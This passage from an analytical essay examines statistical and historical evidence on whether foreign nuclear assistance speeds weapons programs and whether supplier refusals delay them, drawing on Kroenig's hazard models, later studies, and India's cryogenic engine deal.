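Kroenig gives four reasons to expect help to matter. First, a proven design lets engineers skip stages of their own design work. Second, experienced foreigners reduce trial and error. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working, whereas Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on electromagnetic separation. Third, imports can be cheaper than a domestic program, and some suppliers charged little or nothing. Fourth, help can advance a program so quickly that opponents have no time to stop it. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large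 reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, and by the time American intelligence understood how far the project had gone, the United States had few ways left to prevent a bomb.

Designs and technicians save time directly. A low price saves time only if a lack of money was delaying the program, and escaping foreign pressure mostly affects whether a state gets a bomb at all. A single measure of how much more likely assisted states were to succeed combines all these effects.

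### How a hazard model works

Kroenig's main analysis covers 5,901 country-years, such as "Brazil in 1983", from 156 countries. In nine of them, a state acquired nuclear weapons. Kroenig dates acquisition to a state's first nuclear explosion or, if it didn't test promptly, to its first assembled, deliverable weapon. Three of the nine states, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received help. North Korea is not among the nine because its first test, in 2006, came too late for his data.

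A hazard is the chance that a state gets its first bomb this year, given that it does not have one yet. Kroenig used a Cox model, the most common method for studying such chances, which assumes that each state's hazard is a product:

hazard = baseline × multiplier for help × multipliers for wealth, industry, enemies and so on

The hazard ratio is the factor by which assistance multiplies a state's rate of acquiring nuclear weapons. Estimating it involves comparing each state that acquired them with all the states that could have done so at the same moment but did not.

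When China got the bomb in 1964, it and Israel were the only states that had received sensitive nuclear assistance. Suppose that a hundred other states also lacked nuclear weapons, and that the states differed only in whether they had received help. If help made no difference, China was one of 102 equally likely candidates, so its chance of being next was about 1 per cent. If help multiplied the hazard by eight, its chance was 8 in 116, or about 7 per cent. China's test is therefore evidence for the larger multiplier. India's explosion in 1974 is evidence against it, because India had no such help while Japan and Pakistan did. But this evidence is much weaker, because a multiplier of eight lowers India's chance only from 1 in 102 to 1 in 116. The estimate is the multiplier that makes the whole sequence of acquisitions most probable.

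This method handles censoring better than averaging successful programs does, because a state that never got a bomb stays in the comparison for as long as the data cover it. It also avoids the bias that arises because long programs have more time to find a supplier. For example, it counts Pakistan's years before 1974 as unassisted and its later years as assisted.

The calculation uses the order of the acquisitions but not the time between them, which is a drawback for a study of delay. If every acquisition had taken twice as long, with the same states in the same circumstances at each acquisition, the hazard ratio would have been the same.

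### What Kroenig found

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no adjustment | 3.323 (0.951) | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, adjusted | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| 18 states with weapons programs, adjusted | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 2.552 (1.029) | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The coefficients and standard errors are Kroenig's. The other two columns are calculated from them, since each coefficient is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. He reports the adjusted results as percentage increases in yearly risk. Help raised the risk by 711 per cent (to 8.1 times the original risk) among all states and by 338 per cent among states with programs.

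The adjustments cover income per head and its square, industrial capacity, involvement in a long-running rivalry, alliance with a nuclear power, democracy, and two measures of trade. Industrial capacity has by far the largest effect. States that produced steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the hazard of similar states without that capacity. If these ratios are roughly right, a country's own industry mattered more than foreign help.

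The ratio for help falls from 28 to 8 to 4 as the comparison becomes fairer. Most states never tried to build a bomb, so comparing recipients with all other states partly measures whether a state wanted nuclear weapons. Comparing only states with weapons programs removes much of this effect and is the most useful of the four comparisons for estimating delay.

Even there, the result depends heavily on the adjustments. Jo and Gartzke's program dates, combined with Kroenig's dates for help and for Pakistan's and Israel's first weapons, allow a rough check without any adjustment. Between 1945 and 2000, programs ran for a total of about 93 years with help and produced three first bombs, or 3.2 per hundred program-years. They ran for about 147 years without help and produced six, or 4.1 per hundred. In this unadjusted comparison, help appears to make no difference or to do slight harm.

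But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France built four of the six bombs developed without help, and took only 21 of those years. The other unhelped programs produced two bombs in 126 years, or 1.6 per hundred years, half the rate of the helped programs. (This count does not reproduce Kroenig's comparison, which covers 398 country-years and so evidently has wider boundaries.) Allowing for industrial strength is clearly right, but it makes the estimated benefit of help depend on how well a few crude measures capture the difference between, say, Britain in 1950 and Pakistan in 1980.

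### Matching and other checks

Recipients differed greatly from other countries. Kroenig found a long-running rivalry in 76 per cent of country-years with assistance and 27 per cent of those without, and industrial capacity in 75 per cent and 23 per cent respectively. A statistical comparison of such different groups depends on assumptions about how a poor, peaceful state would have behaved if it had been richer and had enemies.

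Matching reduces the guesswork by pairing each helped country-year with the unhelped one most like it in wealth, industry, rivalry and the other adjusted characteristics, and discarding the rest. This left Kroenig with 280 observations from 48 countries. The two groups were now much more alike. Among the helped observations, 77 per cent had a rivalry and 75 per cent had industrial capacity, compared with 74 and 73 per cent of the unhelped ones. Kroenig then reran the hazard model on this smaller sample.

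Kroenig reports that help raised the risk by more than 1,200 per cent in the matched sample. His coefficient gives a ratio of 12.8, or an increase of about 1,180 per cent, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the interval around the ratio runs from 1.7 to 96. He concludes that ignoring the differences between recipients and other states had, if anything, made help look less effective than it was.

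That conclusion goes too far, because matching balances only the characteristics in the data, and these do not include whether a state was trying to build a bomb. Pakistan in 1980 might be matched with a country of similar income that also had a dangerous neighbour but no weapons program. Such matches could explain why the matched ratio is higher than the ratio among program states. Kroenig himself treats the matching "merely as an additional check", because statisticians disagree about how to apply it to data that follow the same countries over time.

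Suppliers also chose which states to help, and Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that they did so mostly for strategic reasons and rarely for money. They were more willing to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less willing to help one they might someday want to invade. A supplier that wants a country near its enemy to have the bomb will probably prefer one able to finish building it. If so, some of the helped states' success would have come without assistance.

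One of Kroenig's secondary results shows that a coefficient can mislead when suppliers choose their customers. He tested whether foreign help with a research or power reactor made a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Recipients were less likely to acquire them, though the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. He suggests that countries may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up the weapons option. Suppliers may also have preferred to sell reactors to countries that had no interest in bombs. Either explanation is more believable than the idea that refusing to sell a reactor speeds up a weapons program.

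The result for sensitive nuclear assistance held in most of Kroenig's other tests. It held when he changed the acquisition dates for states that had not tested a nuclear weapon, dropped the control variables one at a time, used other statistical models, and added assistance to the models from two earlier studies. It also held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the data.

When Kroenig removed any two of those three, the result was no longer statistically significant. He rightly finds this unsurprising, since only one assisted acquisition then remains, but it also shows how little information the data contain. The adjusted model for all states estimates nine coefficients from nine acquisitions, and statisticians normally want many more events than coefficients. The acquisitions of 1945, 1949 and 1952 came before any state had received help, so they provide no direct evidence about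 its effect. That leaves six, and adding another thousand country-years without an acquisition would barely improve the estimate.

### From a hazard ratio to years

A hazard ratio compares two chances and has no unit of time. Tierney, Burdett and Fisher (2025), in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, explain how medical researchers convert one into a length of time, using how long patients survive without the treatment and assuming that the hazard stays constant. In a bladder cancer trial, half of the patients in the control group had died by 37.5 months, and chemotherapy gave a hazard ratio of 0.85. Dividing 37.5 by 0.85 gives 44.1 months, a gain of 6.6 months. If the control group had survived twice as long, the same ratio would have meant a gain twice as large.

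The same reasoning works for weapons programs. If a program without help has a constant yearly chance h of getting a bomb, it waits 1/h years on average. If help multiplies that chance by r, the average gap between the two waits is:

gap = 1/h − 1/(r × h)

As an illustration, the following table applies this formula to the hazard ratio of 4.38 among states with programs. Kroenig did not make this calculation, and the yearly chances in the left-hand column are assumptions.

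| Yearly chance without help | Mean wait without help (years) | Mean wait with help (years) | Gap (years) | Gap across the 95% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 7.6 | 26 | 4 to 31 |
| 4% | 25 | 5.7 | 19 | 3 to 24 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 8 | 1 to 9 |

The hazard ratio determines only the share of the waiting time that help removes, which is 77 per cent in every row. The number of years removed also depends on the annual chance of success without help, which a Cox model does not need to estimate. The rough count of program-years suggests that this chance is about 4 per cent for unhelped programs overall, 19 per cent for the great powers and 1.6 per cent for other countries. Because the chance varies by country, the same hazard ratio could mean a gap of a few years for a strong industrial state and several decades for a weak one.

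Statistical uncertainty adds to the spread. At a 3 per cent yearly chance, Kroenig's result is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 4 to about 31 years. A range that wide would be of very little use to a government deciding whether a refusal is worth the diplomatic harm.

The ratios for all states are no use for estimating delay, because converting them into years treats countries that never wanted nuclear weapons as slow weapons programs. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is a rate of 0.15 per cent a year, or one acquisition every 656 country-years. Applying the ratio of 8.1 to that rate would give the absurd result that help saves about 575 years.

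Some of the figures in the table are not very plausible either. At a 10 per cent chance, a program with help would take 2.3 years on average, less than the three years the United States needed during the war. A constant hazard implies that a program might succeed in its first year, but nobody can build and run a plant that quickly. The 33-year wait at the top of the table is unrealistic because most governments would give up first. Libya abandoned its project after 33 years, and few other countries have kept trying for nearly as long. Part of the 26-year gap therefore represents prevention rather than delay, because some programs would never have finished without help.

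The Cox model also assumes that help multiplies the hazard by the same amount every year. This is doubtful for nuclear assistance, since a plant may take years to build and a blueprint may be useless once local engineers have surpassed it. According to Tierney and colleagues, a hazard ratio can still serve as an average if an effect grows or fades over time, but it may be impossible to interpret if the effect changes direction. That might happen if a complicated foreign design slowed a program at first and helped it later.

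The ratio is easy to misread even as a measure of risk. The medical article *Hazard ratio* distinguishes the relative risk at a given instant from the relative risk accumulated over a period. If a program without help has a 3 per cent chance of success each year, its chance of success within twenty years is about 45 per cent. Help that makes success 4.4 times likelier in any one year raises the twenty-year chance to about 93 per cent, only about twice as high.

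### From help given to help refused

These findings concern the effect of giving help. Using them to estimate the effect of denial requires assuming that a state refused by suppliers would have gained as much from help as the actual recipients did, and that after the refusal it behaved like any other state without help.

Kroenig's data record only whether a state received help. An unhelped state might have been refused, might never have asked, or might never have had a supplier willing to make an offer. The United States had no one to ask in 1945, and many other countries did not ask because they did not want a bomb. Including states with no interest in nuclear weapons makes help look more valuable than it would be to a determined buyer, while including states strong enough to succeed alone makes it look less valuable. The adjustments and the comparison among program states reduce both distortions,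 but neither separates the refused states from the rest. States that never asked also differ from refused states because a refusal may push a state into smuggling or a crash program.

Egypt is Kroenig's main example of a state that was denied sensitive nuclear assistance. In his account, it sought this help from the Soviet Union in the 1960s and then from China, and both refused. Egyptian officials may later have met representatives of the Khan network, but Egypt received nothing from Pakistan. Kroenig contrasts Egypt, which was left with a rudimentary civilian program, with Israel, which found a supplier and acquired nuclear weapons.

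The refusals probably did matter. Gregory (1995), in *Egypt's Nuclear Program*, reports that Egypt asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in 1965 and asked China in 1967. It then signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1970, but got very little from it. Egypt also failed to buy a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, because the sellers insisted on controlling the plutonium it would produce. Gregory concludes that suppliers thwarted Egypt's efforts to obtain nuclear weapons and related technology in the 1960s and 1970s.

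She does not think they were the main reason Egypt's nuclear program as a whole progressed slowly. Salah Hedayat, President Nasser's science adviser, proposed a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Nasser reportedly approved. But Nasser did little to push the plan through, and the money Egypt hoped to get from Libya never came. After Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, which made civilian nuclear technology much easier to buy, its program still moved slowly. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* adds that the 1967 war with Israel wrecked the economy and froze nuclear funding, and that Egypt's leaders never clearly committed to building a weapon.

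Hedayat, however, confirmed in a 1995 interview that Egypt had run a military nuclear program from the early 1960s until Nasser's death in 1970, according to the BESA Center's *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia*. Although he was hardly neutral, having wanted his own engineering firm to lead the work, he was in a position to know.

How long a Soviet refusal delayed Egypt therefore depends on what the Soviet Union might have supplied. Finished weapons would have made Egypt a nuclear power immediately, without a weapons program of its own. The funding freeze of 1967 would probably have blocked the purchase of a reprocessing plant at full price. A free plant, with Soviet engineers to run it, might have overcome both the shortage of money and Nasser's lack of commitment. China received key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants on roughly those terms, so a similar offer to Egypt is plausible.

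Kroenig's statistics cannot be used to choose between these possibilities, because Kroenig does not classify Egypt as a state that was refused help. Egypt counts as unhelped until 1979 and as helped from 1980, because of French assistance with reprocessing. That assistance may be the two hot cells that, according to Gregory, a French company installed in 1982, reportedly to give Egyptian scientists experience in managing nuclear waste. Egypt therefore adds 21 years in which a helped state failed to get the bomb, which slightly lowers the estimated effect of help. Egypt is also missing from Jo and Gartzke's list, which Kroenig used to identify states with weapons programs, so the result most useful for estimating delay omits the article's leading example of denial.

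A direct statistical test of denial would compare states whose requests suppliers granted with states whose requests they refused. A list of requests would be hard to compile because buyers and sellers often keep failed deals secret, and some entries would be ambiguous. In 1975, for example, Iraq asked France for a large gas-graphite reactor, of a type France had used to make plutonium for its own bombs, and France sold it a different reactor. This looks like a denial, but Gregory thinks the main reason may have been that the French manufacturer had stopped making that type. A year later Italy began the assistance that made Iraq one of Kroenig's twelve recipients.

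## Why later statistical work disagrees about assistance

Scholars who followed Kroenig disagree about the effects of foreign nuclear help. Some found that even peaceful help makes weapons programs more likely, while others found that it makes little difference or even holds a program back. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different effects. Help might lead a government to start a weapons program, make a program more likely to produce a bomb, or let a program finish sooner. Refusing help causes delay only if the help would have let the program finish sooner.

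Kroenig's own totals show how easily an effect on starting can pass for an effect on speed. The rate at which states acquire bombs is the product of two quantities:

bombs per country-year = share of country-years with a weapons program × bombs per program-year

In his data, states ran weapons programs in 398 of 5,901 country-years, or 6.7 per cent, and those programs produced nine bombs, or 2.3 per hundred program-years. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.15 bombs per hundred country-years. If some kind of help doubled the number of governments running a program but left the pace of each program unchanged, that figure would rise to 0.30, and a study of all states would correctly report that help doubles the risk of proliferation. But refusing that help to a state with a program already under way would not delay the program.

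### Civilian help and the decision to start

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied the civilian help that Kroenig had left out. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and *Atomic Assistance* (2012) examine agreements between countries to cooperate on peaceful nuclear work, whether or not anyone went on to supply a power reactor. States with more of these agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, according to his critic Nicholas Miller's summary in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Agreements specifically about nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing the bomb.

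The usual explanation is that having a civilian program makes building weapons more tempting. The program trains physicists and engineers, so a later weapons program would cost less. A government that would never have started a weapons program from nothing may then decide to build a bomb after a fairly minor provocation.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested a similar idea for assistance from the IAEA in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency's Technical Cooperation program gives member states nuclear assistance in exchange for their promise not to seek weapons. Brown and Kaplow compiled the program's projects since 1972 and compared them with governments' decisions to seek the bomb. Projects related to the fuel cycle, the chain of processes that makes reactor fuel and deals with it after use, made such decisions more likely. Brown and Kaplow describe the effect as significant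 both statistically and in size.

Both results are hard to interpret because a country has to want an agreement or a project before it gets one. A government already considering weapons has good reason to request fuel-cycle training, and its request would then come before the weapons program without causing it. Brown and Kaplow found the effect in fuel-cycle projects, but this does not do much to show whether assistance causes weapons programs. Those projects would do the most to make a bomb easier to build, but they are also the ones a government planning a bomb would request.

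Refusing civilian help also has a drawback that these studies leave out. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, notes that after India's 1974 nuclear explosion most major suppliers assisted only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. She argues from case studies of how governments made these decisions that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which meant they had more to lose from any later weapons program.

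Her argument changes the counterfactual for any refusal after 1974, because the alternative was usually to supply a reactor with inspections and a treaty commitment attached. If a state would have accepted those terms and kept to them, the supplied program might never have produced a bomb, in which case the refusal could not have delayed one.

### Why power reactors seldom led to bombs

Miller counted only power reactors, operating or under construction. He left out research reactors because many countries, including Denmark, Ghana and Peru, have had one without going on to nuclear power. His data cover 6,198 country-years from 1954 to 2000. He took the dates of weapons programs from an updated version of Singh and Way's list.

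| What counts as an energy program | Weapons programs started without one | Weapons programs started with one | Ratio of yearly rates | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 14 in 5,606 country-years | 1 in 592 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 11 in 5,418 country-years | 4 in 780 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 8 |

Miller reports the country-years and the yearly rates, and the other figures are calculated from these. The comparison is based on only fifteen decisions to start a program. Moving three of them from one column to the other turns an apparent reduction in risk into an apparent increase. Both intervals are wide enough to include a tripling of risk.

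He then adjusted for differences between countries that build reactors and countries that don't, such as income, industry, rivalries and alliances. He compared each year's reactors with the following year's decisions to avoid mistaking a consequence of a weapons program for its cause. He chose not to adjust for sensitive nuclear assistance. If a reactor program helps a country obtain a reprocessing plant, and having the plant makes the country more likely to build a bomb, adjusting for the plant would hide part of the reactor program's effect.

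None of his nine models showed a statistically clear effect, and in seven the estimate was negative. With the broader definition and adjustments for income and industry, countries with energy programs had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons program, while countries with a basic industrial capacity had about seven times higher odds. The unadjusted result depended heavily on Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began. Without Iran, the estimated increase in odds fell from about 2.7 times to about 2.1 times and was no longer close to significant.

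Miller concedes that events this rare limit what his tests can detect, but he thinks a large effect would have produced large positive estimates. That is a fair argument against a large effect, but it is less convincing against a moderate one, which tests based on only fifteen starts would often fail to detect.

The order of events is better evidence for his view. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programs and never pursued a bomb. In France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea, construction of power reactors began only after the weapons program did. Argentina is the only country on the list that had a working power reactor before it sought weapons, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted weapons.

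Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they classify the same countries differently. Miller lists twenty-four countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the eight countries he counts as seeking weapons without an energy program. Fuhrmann counts them as recipients of help from the time they signed. A country that signed before starting its weapons program therefore supports Fuhrmann's conclusion but counts against the link Miller tested. Both findings could be right if governments curious about the bomb tended to sign agreements, while those serious about electricity tended to build reactors.

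Miller thinks reactors did not lead more governments to seek weapons because their political drawbacks offset their technical benefits. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with energy programs faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for the others. They also had more to lose. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear program, most said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

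Sweden is a more surprising case, because denial might have sped up its weapons program. Swedish planners designed their energy program in the late 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons, but they came to rely on heavy water from the United States, and using it for a bomb would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 officials had decided that it would be cheaper to run ordinary water-cooled reactors on enriched uranium. Those reactors made plutonium less suited to weapons, needed American fuel and brought American inspections. Washington was keeping the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. Had it refused to sell, Sweden might have kept to reactors better suited to a weapons program.

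All of this is compatible with Kroenig's result. During the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which said they wanted it for nuclear energy. Reactors may have been fairly harmless in those countries because the plants in Kroenig's category did not come with them, or came late or under inspection. One could accept all of Miller's findings about reactors and still think that refusing to supply a reprocessing plant makes a large difference.

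### Reaching a bomb and reaching it sooner

Miller also asked whether weapons programs were more likely to succeed in countries with energy programs. Of the nine countries with both, four got the bomb (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight with only a weapons program (China, Israel and North Korea).

North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s. Counting it as a country with an energy program raises that group's success rate from 44 to 50 per cent and lowers the rate for countries without one from 38 to 29 per cent. If Bleek's list of programs replaces the list Miller used, countries with energy programs no longer have the higher success rate, at 50 per cent compared with 60 per cent for those without.

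Miller's comparison deals with selection less well than his analysis of starts. It contains too few programs for statistical adjustment, and he recorded whether each country had an energy program in the final year of its weapons program. Longer weapons programs have more time to start building a reactor, so the group with energy programs would tend to have longer weapons programs even if the reactors gave no help.

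Success rates are also a poor guide to speed. France and Pakistan both count as successes, although Pakistan took three times as long by Hymans's dates. South Korea and Libya are both counted as failures, even though Libya kept trying for four times as long.

Combining Miller's classification with Hymans's dates gives a rough idea of pace. The seven countries with energy programs that appear on both lists spent 85 years on their projects and produced four bombs, one for every 21 years of work. Six countries without energy programs spent 101 years and produced three, one for every 34 years. Almost all of this difference comes from Libya. Without it, the countries that had no energy programs produced one bomb for every 23 years of work.

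Even a real difference would be weak evidence about foreign supply. France picked a reactor design that made weapons-grade plutonium without depending on imports, so its energy program contributed to the bomb because no supplier could interfere with it. Miller also suggests that sanctions may lengthen the time needed to build a bomb. If so, an energy program could speed the engineering and slow the purchasing in the same country, and these totals would show only the net result.

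Alexander Montgomery addressed speed more directly in *Stop Helping Me* (2013), a chapter on when nuclear assistance impedes the programs that receive it. Kemp's account of Pakistan, where incomplete drawings of an advanced centrifuge probably delayed the program, describes one way this could happen. This possibility makes any average hard to interpret. If help saves four years in half of the programs that receive it and adds four years in the other half, the average effect is zero even though every program was affected. A government deciding whether to refuse a particular buyer would need to know whether help would speed up or slow down that buyer's program.

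How well a country's scientists work together may help explain the disagreement. *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling*, a 2023 study of ways to predict weapons programs, cites work by Hastings and colleagues that compared nuclear research networks in Iran and Pakistan. They concluded that a nuclear program is more likely to succeed when its researchers are closely connected, because much of the necessary knowledge passes from person to person and does not appear in drawings. Both countries got centrifuge designs that Khan had stolen, but only Pakistan built a weapon. Two countries can't establish a general rule, especially as Pakistan also had Khan himself and Chinese technicians. But the idea fits Libya's unopened crates, and it may explain why the same shipment could save one country years and another no time at all.

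### Disagreements over dates

Start and finish dates matter more in a study of how fast a program moved than in a study of whether it began. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) list ambiguous dates first among five serious problems in this research. They complain that scholars seldom check whether their findings hold up under a different set of dates. They also object that researchers often choose data sets for convenience, use poor proxies for factors such as the nonproliferation regime, and leave out prestige and bureaucratic power. They warn against applying the results to policy too quickly.

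Finishing dates differ by years even for well-studied programs. Hymans's date for Israel, for example, is seven years later than Jo and Gartzke's. The deep learning study uses Bleek's dates, which put both India's and Pakistan's acquisition of weapons in 1987. That is thirteen years after India's first explosion and three years before Hymans's date for Pakistan.

In a study of whether states acquire weapons, moving Israel's date by a few years changes little, since Israel counts as a success either way. Kroenig tried other dates for the states that had not tested, and his result held. Miller's finding about program starts also held when he used other lists of programs. But when the outcome is the number of years a program took, any disagreement about its dates changes that number by the full amount. The seven-year disagreement about Israel is nearly as large as the eight-year gap between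 helped and unhelped programs in Hymans's timelines.

### Testing explanations on new cases

Montgomery and Sagan complain that findings might not hold with different data. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested whether published explanations held for cases that had not been used to develop them.

In out-of-sample prediction, an analyst hides some cases, estimates the model from the rest, and uses it to predict the hidden ones. To test a model on Pakistan, for example, the analyst would estimate the effects of rivals, industry and foreign help from every other country, then check whether those estimates imply a high chance of Pakistan getting the bomb. Including Pakistan in the estimation would make the test too easy, because the analyst would have chosen the coefficients partly to fit what Pakistan did. This problem is greatest when a model has many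 coefficients and few events, as in Kroenig's main model, which has nine of each.

Bell examined 31 variables that scholars had proposed as causes of proliferation. Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his methods and results in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a largely sympathetic reply. Besides withholding cases from the models, he tested whether each variable's effect survived when he changed the other variables. He also used random forests, a machine learning method that repeatedly divides the data into groups and can detect complicated combinations of causes. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

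This is a reason to distrust any precise figure from these models, including a delay calculated from a hazard ratio. It is weaker evidence that foreign help has no effect. According to Solingen and Malnight, Bell does not treat a weak correlation as proof that a variable is not a cause. An effect can be large enough to matter to a supplier and still be of little use in predicting particular events. Suppose help raises a program's yearly chance of success from 2 to 9 per cent, roughly the 4.4-fold increase Kroenig found among states with programs. A forecaster who knew this exactly would still predict "no bomb this year" for every program with help, and would miss every success.

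Solingen and Malnight add that some variables may have failed because they measured the wrong thing. Their example is trade openness, a country's trade as a share of its economy, which scholars use to indicate whether its rulers want to join the world economy. But South Korea's President Park turned towards the world economy in 1964, when his country's trade openness was still very low. Kroenig's adjustments include measures of trade, so they may not remove the political differences between recipients and other states.

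The deep learning study is a weaker answer to Bell than its accuracy suggests. It trained a neural network on 41 variables and 4,587 country-years and correctly labelled more than 90 per cent of the country-years in its test set as showing no interest in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them. But the researchers split the country-years at random, so the network could be trained on Pakistan in 1980 and 1982 and then tested on Pakistan in 1981, which is much easier than predicting a country absent from its training data.

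High accuracy is also easy to achieve when the event is rare. Predicting "no bomb" for every country-year in Kroenig's data would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. The network did worst at identifying acquisitions. The data contain only nine of them, so a test set with a fifth of the observations would include about two.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, also used out-of-sample prediction, but to study when a country with nuclear technology starts a full weapons effort. The deep learning study says they mainly found that a nuclear-armed rival is the strongest predictor of moving from nuclear technology to "nuclear weapons status". This wording is wrong because their finding was about starting a weapons program, not completing one.

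In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow later used the same kind of test to check whether the causes of proliferation have stayed the same. He estimated models from one span of years, tested them on other periods, then moved the span forward and repeated the process. He concluded that the causes had shifted over the nuclear age. Of the six acquisitions in Kroenig's data that bear on the effect of help, three, by France, China and Israel, came before 1970, when suppliers had not yet formed a group to coordinate their refusals. If help worked differently in later decades, a single hazard ratio for 1945 to 2000 averages two different effects, and too few countries acquired bombs after 1970 to estimate the later effect separately.

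## Tracing what a refused item did to one project

Statistical studies average over many programs, most of which never asked for the item that suppliers want to withhold. A historian can instead follow one refused item through one project. The historian first finds out exactly what the supplier refused, when, and whether the project was ready to use it then. The next step is to trace what the engineers did without the item and when the project finished. The hard part is deciding whether something else would have delayed the project anyway.

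### Why a three-year refusal can cost one year

Engineers plan large projects as chains of tasks that run side by side. The longest chain, called the critical path, determines when the project finishes. Any shorter chain has slack, which is how long it can be delayed without delaying the whole project.

A hypothetical missile project needs a working engine and a working guidance unit before its engineers can spend a final year on flight tests. They plan to buy gyroscopes for the guidance unit, but the seller refuses, and making their own takes three years longer.

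| Task | With supply | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain gyroscopes | 1 year | 4 years |
| Build the guidance unit | 2 years | 2 years |
| Guidance ready | End of year 3 | End of year 6 |
| Engine ready | End of year 5 | End of year 5 |
| Flight tests finished | End of year 6 | End of year 7 |

The refusal costs the guidance team three years and the project one year, because the guidance unit would have spent two years waiting for the engine:

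delay = time lost on the item − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)

The delays from separate refusals also cannot be added together. If another seller refuses an engine part and that too takes three extra years to replace, the engine is ready at the end of year 8 and the tests finish at the end of year 9, three years late. The engine refusal alone would have delayed the project by three years and the gyroscope refusal alone by one, but together they delay it by three. Adding up the delays found in several single-item histories will therefore often overstate the delay caused by a whole system of controls.

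The schedule can also underestimate the delay, because it does not account for gyroscope work taking engineers away from the engine. In a country with few good engineers, a refusal that affects one chain of tasks may slow the others and eliminate the slack.

Timing alone does not show that an item mattered to a project. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts that Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter after the Soviet Union obtained $17 million worth of Western-controlled machines, and that the US Defense Department put the cost of compensating at $30 billion. This comparison credits the machines with the whole improvement. To support that, one would need to know that Soviet designers already had a design for a quiet submarine and lacked only the tools to make it.

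### India's contract for a cryogenic engine

India's cryogenic rocket engine is one of the better cases for this method because a signed contract, with a price and a list of goods, shows what India would have received without the refusal. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which must stay extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other engines do, and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for the upper stage of its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). The GSLV was meant to carry communications satellites of two tonnes or more towards an orbit 36,000 kilometres up.

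ISRO had neglected cryogenic engine technology for years before any supplier refused to sell it. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, a team of seven began cryogenic studies in 1971, and ISRO closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered the technology for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined, apparently to keep its engineers working on another French engine, the Viking. When ISRO asked again a decade later, the price was a thousand times higher and the Finance Ministry rejected it. Japan refused, and talks with the United States failed.

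By then ISRO had estimated that developing an engine on its own would take about fifteen years, or six if it imported the technology. Thakur, writing for an Indian army think tank, gives nearly the same figures. In November 1990 the government approved a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic engine, to fly in 1995–96. Two months later ISRO signed with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two finished stages and the technology to make more.

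The United States objected that the sale broke the MTCR's guidelines and said, in a May 1992 statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, that all the regime's members agreed. It barred trade with both organisations for two years. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and a share of the commercial launch market. Russia gave way in 1993, and ISRO's annual report dates the formal suspension to October, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

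Russia withheld the knowledge of how to make the engines but still sold ISRO flight-ready stages. Frontline reports that under the revised contract, Russia supplied four of these stages and two mock-ups for the original price, and ISRO bought three more stages for $3 million each. FlightGlobal reported at the time that these seven engines would serve the first seven GSLV flights. ISRO may already have had some of the manufacturing knowledge, since India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance* (1993) mentions reports that about 80 per cent of the engine drawings had already reached it.

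### The first flight was late for other reasons too

The GSLV first flew on 18 April 2001, five to six years after the original target. That flight used a Russian stage, which Russia had agreed to keep selling, and did not need the refused technology. The whole delay therefore should not be attributed to the refusal.

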